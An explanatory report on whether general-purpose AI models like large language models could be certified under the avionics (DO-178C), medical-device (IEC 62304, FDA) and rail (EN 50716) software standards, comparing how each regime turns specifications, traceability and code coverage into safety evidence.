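# Can general-purpose AI models be certified under avionics, medical-device and rail software standards?

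## What is being certified, and what makes a model general-purpose?

Safety certification is a formal finding, by a public authority or an independent assessor, that a product meets the rules for a stated use. Makers of airliners, heart monitors and railway signalling need this finding before their products go into service. If a product contains software, the finding depends partly on how the maker wrote and tested it. The software standards were developed around programs that engineers write line by line from a written specification. The developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, instead trains it on very broad data, and customers then use it for tasks the developer never listed. Whether anyone could certify such a model depends on what exactly an authority certifies and which feature of the model is the obstacle.

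This report uses "certification" a little loosely for medical devices, to cover three legally different decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA clears most moderate-risk devices after finding them "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. It approves high-risk devices on clinical evidence, and it has a separate route, called De Novo, for novel devices of low or moderate risk.

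### Who certifies, and against what

In aviation, the certifier is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU, both government bodies. The FDA has the same role for American medical devices. European governments instead designate organisations called notified bodies, many of them private companies, to assess all but the lowest-risk devices. In rail, an assessor independent of the development team examines the safety evidence, and a safety authority relies on that assessment when it authorises the system or vehicle.

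Each of these bodies starts from the law, which is usually short, rather than simply checking a product against a standard. For airliners, US regulations require that equipment perform its intended function and that the worst failures be the rarest. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one way to show that a design complies with this rule, and the agency agrees in it to consider other methods that an applicant presents. A further FAA circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), covers software. It recognises DO-178C, a standard that the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE wrote together, as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. The circular is voluntary, but an applicant who chooses this route must follow it in all applicable respects.

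A component that cannot meet DO-178C can still be approved if its maker persuades the authority that other evidence satisfies the same regulation. This is slow and uncertain, and most companies have good commercial reasons to stick with DO-178C, but the alternative matters for the rest of this report.

### Approval belongs to a product in a use

Authorities do not approve techniques, so there is no certificate for neural networks, just as there is none for the programming language C. The eCFR's *§ 21.1 Applicability and definitions* defines a "product" in US aviation law as an aircraft, an engine or a propeller. Anything smaller, from a material to a component, is an "article".

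Articles can get their own approval. The FAA publishes minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment, and a maker whose article meets one receives an authorisation to manufacture it. According to the FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)*, that authorisation does not permit installation, which needs a separate approval against the requirements for a particular aircraft model. Even the authorisation to manufacture requires a published standard for that type of article, with a known function.

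Medical law reaches a similar result by looking at the maker's stated purpose, or "intended use". The FDA has authority only over software functions that meet the legal definition of a device, which, the Congressional Research Service notes, excludes software for hospital administration or for encouraging a healthy lifestyle. The same language model could therefore be used in a billing assistant that the FDA does not regulate and a diagnostic product that it does. In a November 2024 briefing for its advisers, the FDA observed that generative products may query models "that are not themselves medical devices". At a meeting on mental-health devices a year later, according to minutes from the FDA (2025), the committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, limited the discussion to devices with a medical purpose, excluding broadly available AI tools.

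Nobody can therefore say whether a model is certified without knowing which product it is part of and what it does in that product.

### Intended function, requirements and assurance levels

The written statement of that job is the intended function, and nearly all the evidence depends on it. Engineers break it down into requirements, each a single statement about the finished system that a test or an analysis can show to be true or false. Validation checks whether the requirements are complete and faithful to what people need. Verification checks whether the system meets them. A landing aid can pass verification and still be dangerous because nobody noticed during validation that the requirements left out snow.

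A small experimental system illustrates this vocabulary. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) built a neural network that identifies what is plugged into a port on an aircraft computer by comparing the port's current and voltage with reference curves from the laboratory. They used coloured LEDs as a proof of concept, and one requirement is that the system identify each known LED colour. In their analysis of possible failures, confusing two colours in the cabin lights has no safety effect, but mistaking another device for an LED is catastrophic, because driving current through that device could start a fire.

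This severity determines the assurance level, which sets how rigorous the developer's work must be. For small airplanes, *Equipment, systems, and installations* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", a hazardous one "extremely remote" and a major one "remote". Avionics software levels range from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. The level comes from the safety assessment of the whole system, so identical code can have different levels in different uses. For example, Luettig and colleagues assigned their detector level A for emergency lighting and level D for cabin lighting.

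The other industries have equivalent scales, which unhelpfully run in different directions. Rail uses safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and 4 is the strictest. Medical software has classes A to C, where C is the strictest and A the lightest. (The FDA's Class I, II and III are something else again: they grade the device as a whole.)

The same paper by Luettig and colleagues describes a more abstract scheme, the Overarching Properties, which a working group developed with NASA and the FAA. It reduces the demands on any system to three properties. "Intent" means that the defined behaviour is what people actually want, which is roughly validation. "Correctness" means that the implementation matches the defined behaviour under foreseeable conditions, which is roughly verification. "Innocuity" means that any part of the implementation not required by the defined behaviour has no unacceptable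 impact. In a conventional program, innocuity applies to leftovers such as code for an option the customer did not buy, but in a language model installed to do one job, it applies to most of what the model can do.

### How a neural network comes about and how it runs

Consider first a conventional autopilot holding an aircraft's nose at a chosen angle. In its simplest form the control law is one line:

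$$\delta = K_p(\theta_{target} - \theta) - K_d\,q$$

The command to the control surface, *δ*, grows with the gap between the target angle and the actual angle *θ*, and shrinks as the nose's turn rate *q* increases. An engineer chose the two constants and can explain the value of each and the requirement it serves. A real control law has many more terms, but the same holds for them.

A neural network is also arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers *x*, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which computes something like

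$$h = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

where *W* and *b* hold adjustable numbers, the weights, and *σ* is a simple fixed function, for instance one that turns negative values into zero. The output of one layer is the input to the next. The last layer's numbers are the answer: say, the coordinates of a runway's corners.

Nobody picks the weights. They start out random. The developer runs an example with a known right answer through the network, measures the error *L*, and nudges every weight *w* a small step in the direction that reduces it:

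$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

with *η* setting the size of the step. After a great many repetitions the errors on the examples are small, and the developer hopes they will be small on new inputs too. Then the training stops. From that point the network can be as fixed as the autopilot, a table of constants and a recipe for multiplying them.

Language models are trained the same way, on text. The developer splits the text into fragments called tokens and trains the network to predict the next one. Ordinary writing already contains the right answers, so nobody has to define a task. Further training then makes the model more likely to follow instructions. In use, the network gives a probability for every possible next token, a small program picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Developers usually make the choice partly random, which is why the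 same prompt can produce different replies. They can turn this randomness off, so unpredictable wording is partly a matter of settings and a less basic obstacle to certification than it seems.

The program that does the multiplying is ordinary software, and engineers can develop it by ordinary methods. The table of constants, which holds the model's weights, is the difficult part. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* gives the example of a network with thousands of weights, none of which a designer can trace to a higher-level requirement. Large language models have billions of weights or more.

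### Learned, general-purpose, changing

People often object to "AI" in safety-critical products as if it were one property. There are at least three, and they come apart.

A system is learned if its behaviour comes from data. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, describe such functions as "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements". EASA (2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors that a machine-learning model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". This is true both of a tiny single-purpose network, like the LED detector, and of a chatbot.

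A system is general-purpose if its developer did not list its tasks in advance. The EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different downstream systems. Neither definition requires human-level intelligence. EASA also seems to distinguish general-purpose models from human-level AI. According to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the agency's latest draft guidance places artificial general intelligence beyond what anyone can presently certify but includes language models in its scope.

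Aircraft already use general-purpose computers. The LED detector runs on a shared avionics computer that hosts many unrelated applications, and the computer's designers need not know them all. They can still specify how it divides memory and time between programs and what each instruction computes. A language model's uses are also open-ended, but it has no comparable specification.

A system is changing if it differs after release from what the authority examined. The FAA separates "learned AI", which stays static in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps adapting in service, and regards the latter as a research topic. That division is too coarse for language models, because the weights may stay frozen in use while the vendor replaces the whole model every few months, or while the company that deploys it rewrites its standing instructions or connects it to a new database. Any of these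 changes can alter behaviour. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that many generative medical devices are built on third-party foundation models (another name for general-purpose models), so the maker of the certified product may not control when changes happen. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, a consultancy's reading of an FDA paper from August 2026, notes that the agency asked separately about updates initiated by the model's vendor.

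Four examples show how the properties combine.

| System | Learned | General-purpose | Changing after release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autopilot control law | No | No | Only by a new approved version |
| Runway detector | Yes | No | No, if the maker freezes the weights |
| Chest-scan triage network | Yes | No | Sometimes, within limits agreed in advance |
| Large language model | Yes | Yes | Usually, though a user can hold one version fixed |

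The runway detector and the triage network are narrow learned models, each with one defined task and defined inputs and outputs. Runway detection is a real candidate for the cockpit, and a concept paper that EASA published in 2024 works through a visual landing system from the company Daedalean as one of its cases. A typical triage network takes in a chest scan and moves suspected emergencies up the radiologist's queue. Its maker may want to retrain it as new scans arrive. US law now lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the intended modifications and how the maker will assess them, and then make those changes without a new application.

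The last row is the one at issue, and the change listed in its final column is the easiest property to fix. A company can download a model whose weights are public, load it onto its own hardware and leave it unchanged. The other two properties would remain.

### Three readings of the question

Certifying a general-purpose model may mean showing that it meets the standards as written. On this reading, the model is software like any other, and its developer has to satisfy every applicable objective of DO-178C, or of its medical and railway counterparts IEC 62304 and EN 50716, at the level its use requires. Whether a model can be certified may depend on whether it is judged against the law or the standards. The FAA expects its performance-based regulations to be adequate for learned systems whose weights stay fixed, but finds its existing guidance on software and complex hardware "not adequate"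 for them.

Asking whether a model can be certified may also mean asking whether it could meet amended standards, which replace tracing behaviour to requirements with evidence about training data or measured performance. That is partly a technical question and partly a decision about how much uncertainty a regulator should accept. A narrow learned model might satisfy an amended standard that a general-purpose one could not, because a developer can show that data represent a task only once someone has defined the task.

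The question may instead be whether a general-purpose model can be used inside a certified system without meeting the standard itself. For example, a language model might turn a pilot's spoken request into a proposed radio frequency, which a conventional program checks against a published list and the pilot confirms. The safety argument then depends on the check and the pilot. The certificate is for the radio system, of which the model is one part, and the rest of the design has to contain the model's errors.

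## How do the existing standards turn a specification into evidence?

Any sizeable program accepts more combinations of inputs than anyone could test, and a mistake may matter in only one of them. Software standards therefore require more than testing. Developers must also write down what the program must do, build it in steps small enough to check, and keep records that let an outsider follow each step. The authority or assessor spends most of its time examining these records. Avionics has the strictest version of this system.

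### From an aircraft function to a line of code

RTCA and EUROCAE published the first DO-178 in 1982 and the current edition, DO-178C, in December 2011. *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Holloway's NASA paper on the reasoning behind the standard, dates the five software levels to the complete rewrite of 1992 and describes the 2011 edition as an update of that text. DO-178C consists of objectives, activities that would satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence to keep. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European counterpart of the FAA's circular, states that an applicant who uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the assigned level, and that an alternative method must give an equivalent level of software safety.

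Safety engineers first list the ways a system function could fail and grade the consequences. For their LED detector, Luettig and colleagues considered errors about an LED's health as well as its identity. Reporting a healthy LED as broken is a minor failure that leads to early maintenance, but reporting a broken LED as healthy is a major one, because the system then relies on a light that does not work. Designers can sometimes lower the software's level by adding an independent channel.

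Requirements then pass down from the aircraft to the software. One example is the logic for spoilers, the panels that rise from an airliner's wings after landing to reduce lift and help the brakes. In a much simplified version, *A* means "the wheels carry the aircraft's weight", *B* means "the throttles are at idle" and *C* means "the pilot is pulling the spoiler lever".

| Stage | Example |
| --- | --- |
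| System requirement | The spoilers shall extend automatically after landing, and at any time when the pilot pulls the lever. |
| High-level software requirement | The software shall command extension when the wheels carry weight and the throttles are at idle, or when the pilot pulls the lever. |
| Low-level requirement | Every 20 milliseconds, set EXTEND to true if (A and B) or C holds, and otherwise to false. |
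| Source code | `EXTEND := (A and B) or C;` |
| Test | With A true, B true and C false, EXTEND must be true. |

Low-level requirements have to be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information, so the programmer has very little left to decide.

Traceability is the set of recorded links between these rows. A reviewer can follow the links down to check that every requirement was implemented and tested, and up to check that every piece of code corresponds to a requirement. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, lists "trace data" among 22 kinds of record that DO-178C describes, along with plans, coding standards, test results and problem reports.

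Some software requirements do not trace to a system requirement. For example, the switches that detect weight on the wheels bounce at touchdown, so a designer might decide that the software should accept their signal only after 200 milliseconds of steady contact, a figure that does not appear in the system requirement. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement. The software team has to send it back to the safety engineers, because a delay that seems minor to a programmer also lengthens the landing roll.

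DO-178C also covers tables of constants that change a program's behaviour without changing its code, such as the settings that adapt one controller to several aircraft models. The requirements define the table's structure and permitted values, and the developer must show that the table is correct and complete. This assumes that someone can say what each entry's correct value is.

### Levels and objectives

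The level determines how many objectives apply and how many of them need independence, meaning that someone other than the author of the work has to check it. The counts below come from Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools. (Holloway gives 63 objectives for level C where the usual figure is 62, and agrees on A and B.)

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | Structural coverage |
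| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

Levels A and B share nearly all their objectives and differ mainly in how much independent checking and coverage they require. The biggest drop in requirements is from level C to level D. At level D, the developer must still test the software against its high-level requirements, but not its low-level ones. EASA also does not count the design description or source code as part of the approved design, so a level D program can be close to a black box.

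Most of the 71 objectives do not describe the finished software. When Holloway sorted them, 21 seemed to belong to a direct argument that the software is correct, such as the objective that the executable code complies with the high-level requirements. Another 36 concerned how much confidence that argument deserves, and the remaining 14 set its context. Problem reporting is in the confidence group because a team with no system for tracking bugs might write perfect software, but nobody would have good grounds for believing that they had.

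Holloway also identified an unstated assumption in DO-178C, that software is safe enough if it meets its requirements and the safety engineers have done their own work properly. Any danger in the requirements therefore passes into the product, even when the documentation is in order. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in rain and a tailwind, and one main wheel touched down well before the other. The software kept the spoilers and reverse thrust off for about nine seconds, as its requirements specified, because the aircraft did not yet meet the conditions for having landed. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

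Holloway wrote, soon after DO-178C came out, that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial accident to a software error. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and it did so as designed. The standard has a very good record of making software match its specification, but software that matches its specification can still be unsafe.

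### Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise

Tests based on requirements can show that software does what the requirements describe. They are much worse at showing that it does nothing else, because code with no requirement behind it may never run during the tests. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives a second reason to examine the code, which is that two engineers can implement the same requirement differently. One might double *y* by writing 2 × *y*, while another writes *y* + *y* or *y* / 0.5, and the person writing the tests does not necessarily know which version the programmer chose. The tutorial, from NASA, the FAA and two manufacturers, concerns the previous edition of the standard, but DO-178C keeps the same three measures.

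Structural coverage analysis happens after the tests exist. An engineer, usually with a software tool, records which parts of the code those tests exercised.

The weakest measure is statement coverage, which requires every statement in the program to run at least once. For the spoiler line, one test with A and B true and C false is enough. This test would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and".

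Decision coverage requires every decision to be true in at least one test and false in at least one other. A second test, with A false, B true and C false, is enough. But a programmer who forgot the throttles and the lever, and wrote `EXTEND := A`, would pass both tests. The spoilers would then rise during the take-off run, when the wheels are on the ground and the engines are at high power.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes that gap. Besides both outcomes of the decision, the tests must produce both values of every condition in it, and they must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For a decision *f* with conditions *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, this means that for every condition *i* the test set contains two tests, *x* and *x′*, such that

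$$x_i \neq x'_i, \qquad x_j = x'_j \ \text{for all } j \neq i, \qquad f(x) \neq f(x')$$

Three conditions have eight possible combinations of true and false. For "(A and B) or C", these four are enough:

| Test | A: weight on wheels | B: throttles idle | C: lever pulled | Spoilers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | True | True | False | Extend |
| 2 | False | True | False | Stay down |
| 3 | True | False | False | Stay down |
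| 4 | True | False | True | Extend |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and give different results, so A affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 show it for C. The faulty line `EXTEND := A` fails test 3.

In general, MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* separate conditions, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. The difference is small for the spoilers but very large for some real code. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of roughly 20,000 logical expressions in five level A avionics units from 1995. About four-fifths had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At a hundred tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

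Level A also involves a check on the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Tests that run every statement of the source may run three-quarters or fewer of the resulting instructions. The developer has to separately verify any instructions the compiler has added that do not trace directly to the source.

Producing this evidence is expensive. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, describes a survey in which many avionics developers called the MC/DC requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. The paper attributes some of the difficulty to how little practical guidance existed.

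### What untested code reveals

The developer has to explain any gap in coverage, and Hayhurst and colleagues list four possible reasons for one. The tests may be incomplete, in which case the developer writes the missing test. The requirements may be incomplete because the code does something useful that nobody wrote down, in which case the team adds a requirement, reviews it and tests it. The code may be "dead", meaning that no requirement calls for it and it should not be there, and the developer usually deletes it. Or the developer may have deactivated the code on purpose, and must then show that it cannot run by accident.

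Suppose the spoiler programmer misunderstood the lever and wrote "(A and B) or (C and not B)", so that the lever works only when the throttles are off idle. All four tests in the table above still pass, but the coverage analysis reveals that none of them shows whether the second B affects the result. To fill the gap, an engineer needs a test with A false and both B and C true, in which the aircraft is in the air, the throttles are at idle and the pilot pulls the lever. The engineer looks up the expected result in the requirement and finds that the spoilers should extend, but with the faulty code they stay down. Hayhurst and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a programmer types B for A and every requirements-based test still passes.

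Under DO-178C, the engineer must take a test's expected result from the requirement, not the code. A test derived from the code cannot detect a requirement that the code fails to implement, and it tends to confirm the programmer's mistake. Many developers outside aviation use something like this quicker method to raise their coverage figures: they read the untested code, write a test that reaches it and record the code's output as correct.

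Software can achieve full MC/DC and still be faulty. If the programmer had written "A and (B xor C)", where "xor" means one or the other but not both, the same four tests would pass and satisfy MC/DC for the faulty expression. But the spoilers would stay down when the aircraft was on the ground with the throttles at idle and the pilot pulling the lever. The mistake is contrived, and further requirements-based tests would probably catch it, but it shows why Holloway puts structural coverage with the objectives that support confidence. Software can also be correct when its coverage is poor.

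Coverage gives some protection against unintended functions because, in conventional code, an extra function needs extra lines, and measuring coverage reveals any lines that no test reaches. If every part of the code has run in tests and traces to a requirement, the program probably does nothing else, but that inference depends on the link between functions and lines.

### Medical devices: risk first

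Of the three sectors, medicine relies least on code coverage. Its main software standard, IEC 62304, sets no coverage measure for any class of software. The sector relies mainly on a different standard, ISO 14971, which covers managing the risks of the whole device.

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer starts from the device's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It identifies hazards and the sequences of events that could expose someone to them, and estimates each risk from the probability and severity of the harm. It then compares the risks with acceptance criteria it has set itself. Where a risk is too high, the manufacturer tries a safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and only then warnings and training. If a risk remains above the criteria and no further reduction is practicable, the manufacturer can argue that the medical benefit outweighs it. The manufacturer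 continues this work after sale, as complaints and incident reports arrive.

Under DO-178C, an avionics developer cannot excuse a missed objective by pointing out how useful the function is. Medical-device regulation allows some of this reasoning, which it inherited from medicine. Doctors accept dangerous side effects in a cancer drug, for example, because of the drug's benefits.

IEC 62304, first published in 2006 and amended in 2015, covers the life cycle of medical-device software. Software is in class C if its failure could lead to death or serious injury, in class B if the worst outcome is a lesser injury, and in class A if it cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk. To assign the class, the manufacturer has to assume that the software will fail, and may count only protections outside it. In an infusion pump, for example, a mechanical valve that limits the flow of a drug could lower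 the class of the control software, but a second check written into the same software could not.

The class determines how detailed the records must be. Every class requires software requirements and tests of the complete software against them. Classes B and C also require an architecture, checks on individual units and tests of the units working together. Only class C requires a detailed design for every unit. The manufacturer chooses the acceptance criteria for the units, and for class C the standard lists topics to consider where relevant, such as memory overflow and fault handling. Careful manufacturers often include a coverage target in their criteria, although this is optional.

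Traceability matters more. The manufacturer has to link system requirements, software requirements, tests and the risk controls that the software implements. For classes B and C, it must also trace each hazardous situation to the software item involved, then to the specific cause, the measure that controls it and the evidence that this measure works. An auditor can therefore ask what stops the pump from delivering ten times the dose, and follow the records to a test. However, the auditor may not be able to trace an arbitrary line of code back to the requirement that justifies it.

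IEC 62304 also has a category called software of unknown provenance (SOUP), which has no close counterpart in avionics. SOUP is generally available software that was not developed for use in a medical device, or older software without adequate development records. Devices use operating systems, databases and open-source libraries as SOUP. The manufacturer must record exactly which version of each component it uses. For classes B and C, it must also specify what the component has to do in the device and what hardware and software the component needs, and check the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could cause harm. The manufacturer does not need the supplier's design documents or source code.

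DO-178C is stricter here, requiring off-the-shelf software in an aircraft to satisfy the same objectives as any other software. Where records are missing, the applicant has to fill the gap. The SOUP rules therefore come closest in the three regimes to accommodating a component that its user cannot inspect. They still require a written description of what the component must do and an analysis of the risks if it does this incorrectly.

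The legal decision is separate from conformity with the standard. IEC 62304 is voluntary in the United States, but the FDA recognises it and accepts conformity in place of some of the documents it would otherwise expect. FDA guidance from 2023 sets out two levels of software documentation. The higher level applies where a failure could probably cause death or serious injury, and adds a detailed design specification and fuller test records. Neither level requires a set percentage of code coverage. European notified bodies also commonly look for conformity with IEC 62304.

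Most devices that need FDA review before sale reach the American market by substantial equivalence. The manufacturer picks a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and shows that the new device has the same intended use. It must also show either that the technology is the same, or that the differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The evidence for equal safety and effectiveness is often laboratory testing, and sometimes clinical data.

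The comparison is between products, so the software inside can be completely different as long as the device does the same job at least as well. The outcome also depends heavily on the predicate, which may have reached the market by comparison with something older, so a weak early decision can support a long chain of later ones. For a new kind of software, measured performance in a stated use can provide much of the evidence, an option DO-178C does not offer at any level above E.

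Tradition only partly explains the difference. Many medical devices advise a clinician who has time to disagree, and Luettig and colleagues observe that AI in medicine is typically less time-sensitive than in aviation and relies on human oversight. This reasoning fits infusion pumps and pacemakers poorly, but the lighter coverage rules apply to them too.

### Railways: approved methods and an independent assessor

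The rail software standard is EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (CENELEC, 2023). It covers signalling and the software on board trains, and replaces two older standards, EN 50128 and EN 50657. National standards bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw anything that conflicts with it. EN 50716 acknowledges in its introduction that there is no known way to prove that reasonably complex safety-related software is free of faults. It therefore concentrates on the methods developers use and on who checks their work.

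Below SIL 1 to SIL 4 the standard has a fifth level, Basic Integrity, for functions whose effect on safety falls short of SIL 1. For each level, a set of tables grades individual techniques:

| Mark | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| M | Mandatory |
| HR | Highly recommended; a developer who omits the technique must record the reason for using an alternative |
| R | Recommended, and suitable as part of a package |
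| – | No recommendation either way |
| NR | Not recommended; a developer who uses the technique must record why |

The marks for SIL 1 and SIL 2 are identical, as are those for SIL 3 and SIL 4, so in practice there are two levels of strictness, not four. For some activities, CENELEC also lists approved combinations of techniques. At SIL 4, for example, a developer can check and test a component by running tests, measuring code coverage, and using either formal proof or static analysis (examining the code without running it). The assessor must accept an approved combination and may question only whether the team applied it correctly. Other combinations need justification.

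"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban. From SIL 1 upwards, it applies to artificial intelligence, machine learning and software that reconfigures itself during operation.

Like avionics, rail depends on a closed specification, a finite list of requirements meant to cover everything the software does. CENELEC requires it to be "complete, clear, precise, unequivocal, verifiable, maintainable and feasible". The specification must identify every function, interface and relevant mode of operation, including behaviour after a failure. For each function, the test specification gives the sequence of inputs, the expected sequence of outputs and the criteria for success.

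Traceability links requirements to design, design to code, and both requirements and design to the tests. It is highly recommended at SIL 1 and 2 and mandatory at SIL 3 and 4. There are two concessions. For software that predates the project, the team may create the links afterwards if it can show that its checking is as effective as it would have been with links from the start. The team may also keep a part of the requirements, design or code that cannot be adequately traced if it shows that the part does not affect the system's safety or integrity.

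The rail standard's rules on coverage are looser than those in avionics. From SIL 1 upwards, the developer must produce a figure for test coverage, but the standard sets no minimum and notes that a high percentage is usually difficult to achieve. At SIL 3 and 4, the recommended measures for a component include branch coverage, in which the tests take each branch of the code, combined with coverage of either compound conditions or data flow. A developer can use a different measure if they justify it. If some code is impracticable to test, the developer must use another technique, such as static analysis, to show that it is correct.

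The rail standard is most particular about independence. Nobody who writes the requirements, design or code may act as the project's verifier or validator, and the software cannot go into operation without the validator's authorisation. At SIL 3 and 4 the validator may not report to the project manager, because project managers are under pressure to meet deadlines. From SIL 1 upwards the project also needs an independent assessor, who may work for the supplier, the customer or a third party. The assessor has access to all the project's documents, can watch tests and can ask for more of them. The assessor then reports every departure from the standard and judges how much each one matters.

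### The three regimes side by side

The strictest grade in each sector gives the clearest comparison.

| Regime | Closed specification | Traceability | Code coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avionics: DO-178C, level A | Very high dependence. Requirements go down to the detail from which a programmer writes code. | Very high. Links run both ways between requirements, code and tests. | Very high. Tests must achieve MC/DC, and the developer must resolve every gap. |
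| Rail: EN 50716, SIL 3 and 4 | High. The specification must be complete and identify every function. | High. It is mandatory, with an exception for parts that have no bearing on safety. | Moderate. The developer must measure it, but chooses among several measures and has no fixed pass mark. |
| Medical: IEC 62304, class C, with FDA clearance | Moderate. The device needs an intended use and software requirements, but can include bought-in components whose internal design is unknown. | High for risks and their controls, lower for individual lines of code. | Low. Neither the standard nor the FDA sets a required measure. |

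## Which requirements does a general-purpose model fail to meet?

In 2019 SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI, which published a "statement of concerns" in 2021 (SAE AIR6988, EUROCAE ER-022). The document, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, compares the existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems with the way developers typically build machine-learning systems. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reports its conclusion that the existing standards are not adequate for AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry will have to develop new means of compliance.

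SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a later presentation by the committee to the FAA, summarises the gap on one slide. Under the existing standards, engineers work from written knowledge, design software that other people can audit, and write source code that traces to functional requirements. With machine learning, the behaviour comes from data, people cannot directly understand the model's design, and its details do not trace to any functional need.

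The problems on that slide all arise because the model is learned, so they apply to a runway detector as much as to a language model, which also has several others. The slide does not mention generality, and the committee's draft of a new standard leaves it out too. As of August 2025, the first issue of that standard was to cover only supervised learning, where each training example comes with a right answer, and only models that stay fixed in service, at level C or below.

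### Requirements for open-ended input

Suppose a company wants to install a language model that answers pilots' questions about their aircraft's manuals. No test can show whether the model meets the obvious requirement, "the assistant shall answer every question correctly", because it doesn't specify which questions count or what a correct answer to each one contains. A pilot might ask for a checklist step, or about a smell in the rear galley that began after someone reset a circuit breaker. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token sequences. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but they still include far too many sensible questions to list.

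The company could list 500 questions with approved answers. That requirement is testable, but it covers only the listed questions, and if those were enough, a conventional search program could do the job. The company could instead specify a success rate. Luettig and colleagues give the example of requiring a model to recognise an object with 98% probability, and note that someone must then show that the other 2% does not endanger the aircraft. For a runway detector, this problem is at least well posed, because the detector's only possible mistake is to misplace the corners, and an engineer can measure by how much. The manual assistant's errors could range from misquoted page numbers to an instruction to shut down the working engine.

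This also disrupts the safety assessment that comes before the software work. A handful of failures covered everything that could go wrong with the LED detector, but safety engineers cannot list all the ways free text can mislead a pilot. The cautious course is to assume the worst case, which leads to level A or B unless something outside the model limits the harm.

Narrow learned models have a milder version of the problem. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixels make up a runway, which is largely why people train networks to detect runways. But surveyors know where the runway's corners are, so every test image has a right answer. Engineers can also describe the detector's operational design domain, meaning the light, weather and approach angles in which it has to work. Luettig and colleagues warn that even this is hard, because the field lacks a way to assess whether such a description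 is complete and experts leave some of their assumptions unstated. A general-purpose model's inputs have no such boundary, and often no single right answer.

### No requirement behind a weight

Even if the company finds good high-level requirements, at level C and above it also needs low-level requirements detailed enough to write code from. In a neural network, the equivalent detail is in the weights. DO-178C's rules for tables of constants don't solve this problem, because a developer can specify the table's dimensions and number format, but no entry has a correct value to specify. Training the same network again from different random starting values produces a different table that does the job about equally well.

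*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) works through the level C objectives for a small network that recognises the signs beside runways. Some objectives posed no special difficulty. For example, the team had colleagues review the written requirements for the system and its data, as they would for any software. But the paper calls it "practically infeasible" to identify the network's derived requirements directly. These are design decisions, like the 200-millisecond delay in the spoiler example, that safety engineers are supposed to review. A trained network may contain a great many of them, such as relying on a sign's background colour more than its lettering, and nobody can extract a list of them for review.

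Some researchers have tried tracing requirements to the training data instead. Luettig and colleagues describe the data as taking the place of the low-level requirements, though they find that a gap remains between what the requirements specify and what the system does. An early proposal, *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), linked high-level requirements to the training data and recorded every version of the network along with the improvement in its score. A reviewer whose comments appear in the paper's appendix liked the record-keeping but objected that the links give no confidence that the trained network will fulfil its requirements. The objection seems right, since a link to training pictures of snowy runways does not show that the network learned to find runways in snow. Treating the data as the specification also risks circularity, because no dataset could then be wrong.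 Someone still has to write requirements against which to judge the data.

A company deploying a language model can also write standing instructions in plain English. An instruction such as "Never advise shutting down an engine without quoting the checklist" can be traced to a requirement, at least on paper. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) considers applying DO-178C's traceability rules to natural-language documents of this kind, but settles on a weaker form of linkage because traceability in conventional software depends on formal syntax and deterministic compilation. That slightly overstates the difference, since engineers usually write high-level requirements in English too. Once the source code is written, though, compiling it leaves nothing to interpretation, whereas a model may not follow an instruction, and the company has to test how often it does.

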